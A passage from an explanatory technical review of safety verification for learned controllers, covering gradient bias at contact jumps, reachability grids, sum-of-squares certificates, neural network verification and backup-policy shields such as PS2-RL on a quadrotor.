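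Braking harder would prevent many of these crashes, so the expected reward rises by about 335 points per extra m/s². But the average of the exact derivatives is about −7, which points towards braking more gently. In runs where the car stops in time, gentler braking would bring it closer to the wall and earn more. In runs where it crashes, the penalty is 100 whatever the braking rate, so the derivative is zero. The jump in reward between stopping and crashing doesn't appear in the derivative of any run.

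More samples don't help, because the first-order estimate is biased. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) argued this for physical systems in general and proved that the zeroth-order estimate stays correct on average, even across jumps. This is because it compares rewards directly, and random variation in the actions makes the expected reward smooth even when individual outcomes jump.

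Many simulators replace a jump with a steep slope. Suppose the crash penalty now builds up from 0 to 100 over the last millimetre before the wall. The average derivative is then correct in principle. But only about one run in 3,000 stops within that millimetre, where the derivative is around a million. A batch of 100 runs will probably contain no such run, and its derivatives will then agree closely, so the estimate will look precise but be badly wrong. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

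The effect appeared in tests on small simulated systems. When a block pushed another through a spring-like contact, analytic gradients worked better than sampling if the spring was soft and worse if it was a hundred times stiffer. When one object had to move a second one by friction, analytic gradients improved the plan quickly at first, then pushed the plan past the point where the object slid off. In a tennis-like game, a policy with 21 parameters had to bounce balls towards a target. The policy trained on analytic gradients still missed many balls, while sampling found a policy that worked.

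Contact is the best-studied case, but the argument also applies to other jumps. A cruise controller may switch modes when the gap to the next car falls below 30 metres. A pedestrian either steps into the road or stays on the kerb, and a software command either deletes a file or leaves it. A stiff spring is a reasonable approximation of a hard collision, but a half-deleted file has no obvious physical counterpart. An agent can still learn in such environments by sampling.

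Proofs based on barrier functions have to treat jumps separately. Ames and colleagues model a walking robot with a differential equation while a foot swings and with a jump, an instantaneous change of state, when the foot lands. To make the foot land on a stepping stone, they keep it inside one circle and outside another throughout the swing, and the space between the circles ends at the stone. The barrier conditions cover only the swing, so a proof of invariance over many steps must also show that each landing leads back into the safe set. This requires knowing when landings happen and how they change the state.

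### Exploding gradients

Smooth dynamics can also cause problems. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Gradients are Not All You Need* that a gradient through a simulation contains a product of matrices, one for each step, which hold the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. If every step amplifies small changes by 10%, 200 steps amplify them about 190 million times. If every step shrinks them by 10%, 200 steps reduce them almost to zero.

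In chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, small differences grow exponentially. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that the gradients of a recurrent neural network, which feeds its output back into itself, always diverge when its states settle into chaotic motion. Metz and colleagues saw the same problem with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot in Brax. The objective looked smooth when averaged over random variation in the actions, but the variance of its analytic gradients grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Averaging more samples reduces this variance, but the number needed also grows exponentially.

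When the dynamics have large derivatives, sampling can estimate the gradient more accurately than differentiating through the simulator. Suh and colleagues show that the variance of the sampled, or zeroth-order, estimate grows with the number of steps and action variables but doesn't depend on the size of the dynamics' derivatives, as long as the total cost and the policy's own derivatives stay bounded. Large derivatives aren't a problem for the car, because a small error in its speed causes a position error that grows steadily rather than exponentially.

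### Mixed gradients and softer contacts

SHAC limits exploding gradients by cutting off the gradient after a few steps. Suh and colleagues proposed a weighted average of the zeroth-order and first-order gradient estimates, which also deals with jumps. The estimate that varies less gets more weight, but the first-order estimate loses weight if the two differ too much. On the tennis task, this method learned slightly faster than sampling alone.

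Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reran these experiments. They confirmed the bias but found that the permitted disagreement had to be tuned by hand, with values from 0.005 to 100 million depending on the task. Their own test compares how much the rewards and the gradients vary within a batch. If the rewards vary a lot but the gradients barely vary, the batch has probably missed a jump, so the algorithm uses only the zeroth-order estimate. A single setting of this test worked on all the original tasks.

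Onoda and colleagues needed no test for jumps on three standard robot benchmarks. They made the contacts ten times stiffer than usual for Ant and fifty times stiffer for Hopper, a one-legged robot. On both, they got the best results by weighting the two estimates by their variance, separately for each time step and action variable. Most methods did about equally well on the third benchmark, balancing a pole on a cart. Ordinary noise seems to matter more on these benchmarks than the hidden bias Suh and colleagues warned about, though three benchmarks are a small sample.

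*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist et al., 2025) changes the simulator instead. MuJoCo models a contact as a force that grows as two bodies overlap. Realistic hard contacts require a very stiff force, and at the default time step of 0.002 seconds the resulting gradients fluctuated wildly. Smaller steps correct this but slow the simulation, so the paper's method uses them only where accuracy requires it. Adapting the step size doesn't work for a perfectly elastic bounce, in which the velocity reverses instantly. In the paper's example, the gradient had the wrong sign at every step size. An earlier method avoids this error by computing the exact moment of impact.

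Another difficulty is that bodies exert no contact force until they touch. If a billiard ball misses its target, the gradient doesn't show how to adjust the shot to hit it. Paulus and colleagues add small artificial forces between nearby bodies, but only when computing gradients, so the simulated motion stays realistic. With these forces, a planner found a way to bounce a ball off a racket on a prosthetic arm and catch it with a simulated muscle-driven hand. Without them, gradients could not solve the task. Another task didn't need the artificial forces. In it, a planner using gradients made a hand with 39 muscle-tendon units swap two balls reliably, which a planner that sampled up to 1,024 candidate movements at a time did not manage.

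These gradients deliberately don't match the simulated physics. This does little harm in planning, because the planner tries each candidate in the realistic simulation and keeps the best. But it would be dangerous in a barrier condition, because a force that doesn't exist could make an unsafe action look safe.

### Proofs without derivatives

A proof can avoid derivatives by requiring h to be at least zero after the next step, instead of limiting how fast h changes. The half-second test on the car did this, and the method works just as well if the next state is the result of a jump. However, the condition is usually no longer linear in the action. For the car it is quadratic and still easy to solve, but with a complicated model the shield may have to search for a safe action.

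Finite models need no derivatives. The algorithm that Alshiekh and colleagues used for the water tank needs only the possible transitions between states, so it can handle a valve that is either open or closed. Fulton and Platzer's hybrid programs also treat a switch from accelerating to braking as a discrete step. A worst-case model can include jumps too, because its set of possible next states may consist of separate pieces. For a pedestrian on the kerb, the set would include both stepping out and staying put, and the car would have to be safe either way. The number of combinations doubles with each additional pedestrian, reaching 1,024 with ten.

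## Why does the cost of a proof grow with the size of the system?

The car has two state variables, and one formula, v²/(2b) ≤ d, describes its safe region. A quadrotor drone usually has twelve: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Nobody has such a formula for most systems of that size, so software has to search for the safe region, and the computation this takes can grow much faster than the number of variables. Grids, algebraic certificates, neural networks and long horizons each cause this growth in a different way, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

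### Grids

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest region in which a system can stay safe. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) value it because it handles nonlinear dynamics, limited actuators and bounded disturbances.

The engineer first gives every state s a margin l(s), which is negative in forbidden states and zero or more elsewhere. For the car, l = d. The method then gives each state a value V(s), which is the smallest margin that occurs in a run from s if the controller acts as well as possible. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* describes this value as the closest the system gets to the danger zone under the best possible control. The safe region is the set of states where V is at least zero.

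The car's best option is full braking, and it is closest to the wall when it stops, so V = d − v²/(2b). This is the same function that served as the car's barrier function. In discrete time, the value function satisfies

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows s after action a. The smallest margin in a run is either the present one or the smallest one still to come. At 45 metres and 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², the present margin is 45. Half a second of full braking leads to a state with V = 5, and coasting leads to one with V = −5. The better of the two is 5, so V = 5 here as well, and the car can stop 5 metres before the wall. If the brakes may deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s², the equation also takes the minimum over that range, as if an opponent chose the braking strength, and V drops to −5.

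In continuous time this becomes a partial differential equation containing the gradient of V. The equation rarely has a closed-form solution, so software lays a grid over the state space, sets V = l at every point and applies the equation repeatedly, working backwards in time. Each round visits all Mⁿ points of the grid, where M is the number of points per variable and n is the number of variables. The table assumes 100 points per variable and 8 bytes per value.

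| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1 million | 8 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 8 trillion terabytes |

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that a robot arm usually needs at least two variables per joint, one for position and one for velocity, so an arm with six joints already has twelve. A coarser grid with ten points per variable would reduce the total for twelve variables to 10¹² points, but on a 100-metre road the points would be 11 metres apart.

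Other kinds of complexity add less computation than extra variables do. For systems that switch between modes, such as a robot that stands and jumps, Borquez and colleagues calculate that the computation their algorithm needs grows linearly with the time horizon and quadratically with the number of modes. Going from one mode to three therefore multiplies the computation by nine, whereas adding a single variable multiplies it by 100. The finished result is fast to use. Their safety filter for a simulated jumping robot took 0.16 milliseconds per query. But a change in the dynamics or the obstacles can make the stored values wrong, and the computation then has to start again.

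*From Space to Time* (2025) puts the practical limit of grid methods at five or six state variables. Shih and colleagues cite a computation with only four variables that took three days. Some problems, such as a linear system with a quadratic cost, have a structure that makes the grid unnecessary. A small matrix can represent the value function in that case, and with twelve variables it has 78 distinct entries, while the grid would have 10²⁴. Neural networks can also approximate the value function, as in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), but the approximation must then be checked separately.

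### Algebraic certificates

A certificate describes the safe set by a formula, so nobody has to store a value for every point. The difficulty is to find the formula and prove that it works. Suppose an engineer wants to show that the car's invariant set contains no forbidden state. With b = 5 m/s², this means that d ≥ 0 whenever h = d − v²/10 is at least zero. One line proves it:

d = h + (v/√10)²

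A square is never negative, so d is at least as large as h. Sum-of-squares programming automates this kind of argument. To prove that a polynomial p is non-negative wherever another polynomial g is, software searches for a multiplier μ such that both μ and p − μg are sums of squares. In the car's case, p is d, g is h and μ is 1. The conditions that keep a system inside a set have a similar form, at least when the dynamics are polynomial.

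The search for a proof is more manageable when polynomials are required to be sums of squares instead of merely non-negative. Jaffar (2026), in *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*, notes that deciding whether a polynomial is non-negative is NP-hard from degree four onwards, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Deciding whether it is a sum of squares is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices that software can solve to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. However, this stricter requirement rules out some valid proofs. For example, the polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, yet it is not a sum of squares. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

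The matrix in this program has one row for each monomial, a product of variables such as d, dv or v². To test a polynomial of degree 2k in n variables, the software needs all monomials up to degree k. For the car with k = 2, they are 1, d, v, d², dv and v², so the matrix has six rows. In general it has C(n+k, k) rows, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| State variables n | Rows for k = 2 | Rows for k = 3 | Rows for k = 4 |
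|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 28 | 84 | 210 |
| 12 | 91 | 455 | 1,820 |
| 24 | 325 | 2,925 | 20,475 |

Jaffar calls this growth the principal obstacle to scaling, though the cost of a grid grows far faster. At a fixed degree, the cost of a proof grows polynomially with the number of variables, so *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) predicts that the technique should scale better than methods that divide up the state space. Polynomial growth can still be steep. In *Algebraic Proofs of Path Disconnectedness using Time-Dependent Barrier Functions* (2024), the work per solver iteration grows like N⁶ᵏ, where N counts all the variables in the constraint. For k = 2, doubling the number of variables can therefore multiply the work per iteration by about 4,000.

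The degree is often the bigger problem, because nobody knows in advance how high it must be. A complicated safe region may need a high-degree polynomial to describe it. With 24 variables, raising k from 2 to 4 makes the matrix 63 times as wide.

Rewriting the dynamics as polynomials can also add variables. Robot dynamics usually contain sines and cosines, which aren't polynomials. An engineer can replace each angle with two variables, its sine and cosine, but this increases a quadrotor's variables from 12 to 15 and, for k = 3, its rows from 455 to 816. The engineer can instead approximate the dynamics with polynomials, but then the proof covers only the approximation. Unknown coefficients add even more variables. In *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025), they enter the search as variables, so a system with two state variables and one action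 already has 11, and the direct search was not tractable beyond two state variables.

Reformulating a problem can also make its proof smaller. *Algebraic Proofs of Path Disconnectedness* describes a constraint in seven variables, three of them control inputs, that needs a matrix with 1,716 rows for k = 6. Eliminating the inputs reduces this to 210 rows. Another option is to allow only matrices with large diagonal entries, which replaces the semidefinite program with a problem that takes less computation to solve but misses more proofs.

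### Neural networks

Without a shield, a proof has to cover the policy's neural network itself. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so each unit is either on or off. Once a verifier has fixed which units are on, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But N units allow up to 2ᴺ combinations. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 300 units per network, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

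Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is quick to check whether a given input makes the network break the specification, but no known algorithm always finds such an input quickly. An algorithm that did could also be used to solve every other NP-complete problem quickly.

The connection becomes clear from 3-SAT, a famous NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

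1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − (1 − z))

is 1 when this clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. One unit per clause, plus a few that rule out fractional inputs, turns the whole list into a network. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

Verifiers avoid most of the combinations with bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, ranges guaranteed to contain the outputs rather than their exact values. For example, a network might take one input x between −1 and 1 and output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the sum by 2. But the two units are never on together, so the output never exceeds 1. If the specification requires an output of at most 1.5, the network meets it, but the interval bound can't prove that it does.

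Linear bounds do better because they depend on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the specification without examining any combinations. For larger networks, linear bounds are often too loose. The verifier then uses branch and bound, which picks a unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and computes tighter bounds for each. In the worst case every split doubles the work, so the total again grows exponentially, but a few splits are often enough.

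A yearly competition tests which tasks neural network verification tools can solve. A tool solves a task by proving the property or finding a real violation of it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools again combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

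| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Region to check | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | about 9,400 | Small changes to one image | 178 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
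| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | Ring-shaped parts of the state space | 80 of 80 |

The image classifier has at least 34,000 times as many parameters as the safety certificates, but this doesn't mean that verifiers can handle control policies of that size. In the region around a single image, many units stay on or stay off, so the verifier has little to split into cases. A safety certificate has to hold everywhere in the state space, and the network being verified also contains the dynamics and the policy. The size of the region and the number of inputs can matter more than the number of parameters. The tools solved all 32 tasks on another set of networks with only two inputs. Some of these networks had 67 million parameters, although most of the weights were zero.

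Even the best tools still sometimes fail to verify image classifiers. Before the competition, its organizers ran the eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 tasks with classifiers trained to be easy to verify. About 5% of the tasks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. On one data set, widening the network raised the unfinished share from 6.6% to 14.3%, but widening made no difference on the same images when larger changes to them were permitted.

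### Long horizons

Reachable sets get harder to compute as the horizon grows. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, treat both the policy and the dynamics as neural networks and compose them K times to get the state after K steps. A policy with 100 units therefore contributes 5,000 units to the composed network over 50 steps. The computed sets are also over-approximations, so any excess in one step carries over into the next.

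The excess can be large even when the true set doesn't grow. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step, and the verifier stores each set as an upright square. Each rotated square needs an upright square √2 times as wide to contain it, so after ten steps the computed set is 32 times as wide as the true one.

Slower growth also compounds. If a bound widens by 20% per step, it is about 15 times as wide after 15 steps and 9,100 times as wide after 50. An uncertainty of 10 centimetres in a car's position would grow to 1.5 metres and then to 910 metres, far wider than any road. A sensor accurate to 1 centimetre instead of 10 would delay this growth by only about 13 steps. Tighter bounds would help more. If they widened by 10% per step, the original 10 centimetres would grow to less than 12 metres after 50 steps.

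This growth isn't inevitable. Shapes that can turn with the set, such as zonotopes, would remove the error in the rotation example, though nonlinear dynamics introduce new errors. A policy that corrects deviations also counteracts the growth. If the policy shrinks differences between states by 20% per step while the verifier's bounds widen by 20%, the width is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 at each step, and after 50 steps the set is only 13% as wide as at the start. Wu and colleagues take advantage of this by training the policy to keep the computed bounds safe over a horizon that they gradually extend. They also train several policies for different starting states, because a smaller starting set is easier to verify.

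Another way is to start again before the bounds get too wide. Jaffar computes funnels, which are sets around a planned path. A system inside a funnel can't leave it until the path ends. If each funnel ends inside the start of the next, the guarantee carries over, and any number of funnels can follow one another without accumulating error. But finding each funnel takes a sum-of-squares search, so the difficulty shifts from handling a long horizon to finding algebraic certificates.

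### What do worst-case results mean in practice?

Some verification problems have no general solution. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete jumps between modes, and Borquez and colleagues note that determining its exact reachable sets is undecidable in general. No algorithm can take any hybrid system and any forbidden set and always finish with the right answer. The standard argument encodes a computer program in the system, with the modes as lines of code and the continuous variables as memory. If the forbidden state is the one in which the program stops, a verifier that always worked could determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

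These results concern the hardest cases, and the system an engineer wants to verify may be much easier. The car is a hybrid system if its controller switches between braking and accelerating, yet its proof takes a few lines. Borquez and colleagues report that their approximate algorithm works well on real robots, although it is not guaranteed to finish for every system. Neural networks can also be easier to verify than the worst case. One set of competition tasks consists of 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, rewritten as networks, and four tools solved all 100 problems. Engineers can also choose their problem to some extent, for example by training a policy that is easier to verify.

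Unlike a worst-case bound, the size of a uniform grid applies to every system. With 100 points per variable, a grid in twelve dimensions has 10²⁴ points even if the system is simple. A proof that P = NP would give fast algorithms for all NP-complete problems, but it would not shrink the grid. The number of rows in a full sum-of-squares matrix is likewise fixed by n and k, unless the problem has a structure that removes some of them.

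### Would faster computers or AI-written proofs remove the problem?

Faster hardware helps least with grids. At 100 points per variable, a computer with a thousand times the speed and memory could handle only one more variable, because each variable multiplies the number of grid points by 100. For sum-of-squares programs with k = 2, if the work grows like N¹², the same computer could go from 12 variables to about 21. Jaffar found that most of the computing time went into setting up the semidefinite program rather than solving it, so better software could also reduce it.

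Better hardware and algorithms have made neural network verification much faster. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, single properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task. But in the worst case, a thousandfold speed-up allows only ten more splits, because each split can double the work. For long horizons, the same speed-up could be used to cut the starting set into smaller pieces. With six variables, cutting each range into three gives 729 pieces, and if bounds widen by 20% per step, this extends the horizon by about six steps.

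Unlike faster hardware, AI may find a short argument that replaces the search. For the car, comparing the distance with v²/(2b) makes a grid of 10,000 points unnecessary. An AI that found such a formula for a system with twelve variables would avoid the grid too, though some systems may have no short formula. Guessing which few monomials matter could shrink the sum-of-squares matrix, and finding an invariant set would remove the horizon problem. In each case a proof checker could confirm the result, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

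Researchers also use AI to write verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, with 97% of the winner's score in the main track. It returned no incorrect results there, while eight of the other twelve tools returned at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal for the competition is proofs that others can check.

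There may be an unavoidable limit on how short safety proofs for neural networks can be. One bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but showing that it is safe means ruling out every bad input. Claims that no bad input exists belong to the class coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is different from its counterpart, NP. If they are right, then in any proof system some safe ReLU networks have only extremely long proofs, whether a person or an AI writes them. An engineer who wants a short proof may have to train a different network.

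## How large are the systems verified so far?

Given an accurate model, researchers have trained neural network policies for quadrotors with ten and twelve state variables and proved them safe. But the number of variables alone is a poor measure of progress. The proof for twelve variables covers 0.3 seconds of flight, while the proof for ten has no time limit. A certificate from November 2026 covers a network with 13,659 variables, but only because the network's structure is unusually convenient.

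### Extending the horizon step by step

Wu and colleagues assume that a small ReLU network describes the dynamics and that the verifier has all its weights. For the full quadrotor, this network has two layers of 16 units. Training starts from a policy that an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm has produced, and from a grid of boxes that covers the starting states. It then follows a curriculum in which phase k deals with the k-th step:

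1. For each box, the verifier computes a range that contains every state the system could be in after k steps.
2. Each box whose range touches a forbidden state adds a penalty to the training loss. Training continues until no such box is left or the permitted number of attempts runs out.
3. Boxes whose range comes close to a forbidden state go into a buffer, and later phases keep training on them. Without the buffer, a change that makes step 30 safe could make step 12 unsafe again.

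The penalty measures how far the range overlaps the obstacle. If an obstacle lies between positions a and b, and the verifier places the drone somewhere between l and u, the penalty is

max(u − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0)

If the obstacle lies between 10 and 12 metres and the drone between 9 and 10.5 metres, the penalty is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It reaches zero once the upper end of the drone's range drops to 10 metres. Because the verifier's bounds are differentiable, gradient descent can lower the penalty either by moving the drone's path or by making its behaviour easier to bound.

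Differentiating through many steps takes a lot of memory, so Wu and colleagues split the horizon into intervals and use the range at the end of one interval as the starting set for the next. At a horizon of eight steps on the full quadrotor, this reduced the time for 20 rounds of training from 404 seconds to 50.

After the last phase, the verifier checks the whole horizon, and some boxes usually fail. An algorithm groups the failed boxes by violation, such as hitting a particular obstacle, and fine-tunes a copy of the policy for each group. It repeats this until every box has a policy with a proof. At run time, the system looks up the box it starts in and uses the matching policy. Lane following needed only one policy. On the full quadrotor, a single policy was verified for only 75% of the starting region.

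The table compares the results with those of five safe reinforcement learning algorithms that do not use the verifier during training. Each comparison figure is the best that any of the five achieved, so the two comparison figures in the same row may come from different algorithms.

| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Verified steps, best comparison | Reward | Reward, best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
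| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle avoidance, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Full quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Training for verification clearly increases the number of verified steps, and on most tasks it reduces reward only slightly. The exception is lane following, where each step earns e^(−x), with x the distance from the ideal state (centred in the lane, pointing straight ahead, at the target speed). The verified policy never leaves the safe set, but its reward of 214 over 500 steps corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.85, compared with about 0.27 for a reward of 383.

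A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps are one second and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. Even 0.3 seconds is long enough for a crash. The lowest starting positions are 5 centimetres above an obstacle that stands in for the ground, and a drone with its motors off would fall that far in a tenth of a second.

Beyond the verified horizon, the only evidence of safety comes from testing. Wu and colleagues sampled ten million starting states for each task, ran the policies for 500 steps (ten seconds for a quadrotor), and found no violations. On the full quadrotor, the best comparison algorithm stayed safe from only 88% of the starting states.

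So the policies are probably much safer than the proofs can establish. However, the system can't renew its proof mid-flight, because the proof applies only to states in the starting region. For the full quadrotor, every speed, angle and rate of rotation in that region is within 0.05 of zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than one based on an invariant set, but argue that it is more practical. The proof also covers the ReLU network rather than the physics that the network approximates, and the paper gives no bound on the difference between them.

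### Backup policies

Once the car has stopped, it can stay there forever, so a shield can work without a formula for the safe region. Before allowing an action, the shield simulates that action followed by full braking and checks whether the car stops before the wall. At 45 metres and 20 m/s, this test rejects coasting, as the formula v²/(2b) ≤ d did, but the shield only has to simulate one run.

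Osbert Bastani brought this approach to reinforcement learning and called it model predictive shielding. It requires a backup policy (here, full braking) and a base set (a small set of states in which some controller is known to keep the system safe). *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the approach to dynamics with random noise.

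Together, the backup policy and the base set define a larger invariant set. Let Φ(x, t) be the state that the backup policy reaches from x after t seconds. The set contains every x for which

Φ(x, t) is safe for all t from 0 to T, and Φ(x, T) is in the base set

If a system in this set follows the backup policy, it stays in the set, because it is already on a safe path to the base set. The shield can check whether a particular state belongs to the set with a single simulated run, or rollout, so it doesn't have to compute the whole set.

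The size of the set depends on the quality of the backup policy. A backup policy that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so its shield would start to intervene at about 80 metres, although the car could safely start braking at 40. A poor backup policy therefore makes the agent overcautious but does not invalidate the proof.

Model predictive shielding accepts or rejects each action. A backup control barrier function computes a number from the same rollout, so a shield can also find the closest permitted action. The number is the smaller of two values, the smallest safety margin along the rollout and the margin by which the rollout ends inside the base set. For the car with full braking, the smallest safety margin is again d − v²/(2b).

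The shield applies the barrier condition at a series of points along the rollout. This requires the derivative of each point with respect to the current state, so the dynamics must be differentiable. But every condition is linear in the action, and from any state in the invariant set, the backup policy's action satisfies them all. The shield therefore always has at least one permitted action, even when the actuators are weak.

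### PS2-RL

Engineers usually design the backup policy by hand, and simple designs tend to recover from only a small part of the safe states. PS2-RL, the method of Yun and colleagues, learns the backup policy instead. The engineer has to certify only a small base set around an equilibrium and a linear controller that keeps the system in that set.

In the first phase, reinforcement learning trains the policy that brings the system back to the base set. A run receives a reward of β^N if it arrives safely after N steps, where β is slightly below 1, and zero if it enters a forbidden state first. With β = 0.99, arriving after 50 steps earns 0.61 and arriving after 100 earns 0.37, so the policy learns to return quickly. This policy network doesn't have to be verified, because if it performs badly from some state, the rollout from that state fails and the state isn't part of the invariant set.

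The second phase trains the policy for the actual task through a projection layer that enforces the backup barrier conditions. If each run starts inside the invariant set, the guarantee holds whatever the task policy outputs, including during this training. To test how much training with the layer matters, Yun and colleagues added it only after training. The quadrotor stayed safe on every flight, but its tracking was 41% to 45% worse. No flight was safe when they trained with the layer and then removed it.

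#### Why the cost grows more slowly

When a system goes from five variables to ten, a grid with 100 points per variable grows by a factor of 10¹⁰, while the computation for a rollout grows by a factor of about eight. The rollout uses an n × n matrix to track how each of the n state variables depends on each of the n starting values. Every simulated step multiplies this matrix by another n × n matrix, which takes about n³ multiplications, so a rollout of N steps takes about N·n³. With ten variables and 100 steps, that is 100,000 multiplications, which is trivial for a modern processor.

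The projection adds computation that depends on the number of action variables and inequalities, but not directly on n. For the quadrotor with one safety rule, the projection has four action variables and 110 inequalities. Two more rules raised the number of inequalities to 312, but training took only 13% longer and each decision 32% longer.

This cubic growth applies only to the computation for a single decision, not to the work of learning a good backup policy. The invariant set also isn't guaranteed to stay large enough to be useful as systems grow. For a much larger robot, the learned backup policy might fail from almost everywhere outside the base set. The proof would still be valid, but the robot could hardly move. Yun and colleagues tested systems with three and ten variables, so any claim about larger systems is extrapolation.

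#### Results on the quadrotor

The quadrotor in these tests has ten state variables because its rotation rates are commands rather than part of its state. It must follow a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres while flipping over completely. The loop's highest point is at 3.5 metres, but the quadrotor must never rise above 3 metres, so even a perfect policy has to leave the path. Yun and colleagues trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy on 1,000 flights.

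| Method | Safe flights | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, low penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Soft actor-critic, high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Soft actor-critic with a learned penalty weight | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimization | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL, an explicit barrier function used as a shield | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
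| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL with a learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |

PS2-RL had the lowest error of all the methods, including those that often broke the rule. Most of its advantage over the hand-designed version came from near the ceiling, where the learned backup policy recovered from 69% of the tested states and the hand-designed one from 36%.

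CBF-RL might have done better with a different barrier function. The one tested could use only thrust to stay below the ceiling, because the rotation commands affect height less directly. Soft actor-critic with a high penalty broke the rule on about one flight in a thousand, and never by more than 4 millimetres. So in this test, PS2-RL's practical advantage over a well-chosen penalty was mainly better tracking rather than fewer violations. But PS2-RL's safety follows from a proof about the model, while the penalty method's safety was only observed.

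The smaller test system was a simplified vehicle, described by three variables, that had to stay in its lane. Because the system is small, Yun and colleagues could compute the largest possible invariant set on a grid. The learned backup policy recovered 98% of that set on the cross-section they examined, using a longer rollout than in the main tests. This comparison isn't practical for the quadrotor.

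Model predictive shielding kept the vehicle in its lane on only 97.8% of runs. Like every method in the comparison, it acted only at fixed intervals, and a proof that doesn't cover the time between actions can fail in practice. PS2-RL also checks its conditions only at discrete times and at a finite number of points along each rollout. Its theory covers the motion in between only if the dynamics are smooth enough and the control rate is fast enough.

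The quadrotor required modest computation. On a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017, its backup policy trained in 40 minutes and its task policy in 12.75 hours. After training, each decision took 0.62 milliseconds.

The demands on the model are harder to meet. The proof requires deterministic dynamics, so it doesn't cover disturbances such as gusts of wind. The action must also enter the equations linearly. Yun and colleagues say a differentiable simulator could replace the equations, but they leave this to future work, along with uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware.

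### A network with 13,659 variables

Some systems have a structure that makes most states irrelevant to the proof. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses one such structure, an order between states. A system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable later. In a road network, for example, extra cars on one stretch may increase congestion elsewhere but never reduce it.

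If position is measured towards the wall, the car is monotone under full braking, meaning that starting further forward or faster never leaves it further back or slower. Simulating the worst start, 52 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, therefore covers every start between 52 and 54 metres at speeds from 15 to 20 m/s. A box of starting states in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, but a monotone system needs a check only at the highest and lowest corners.

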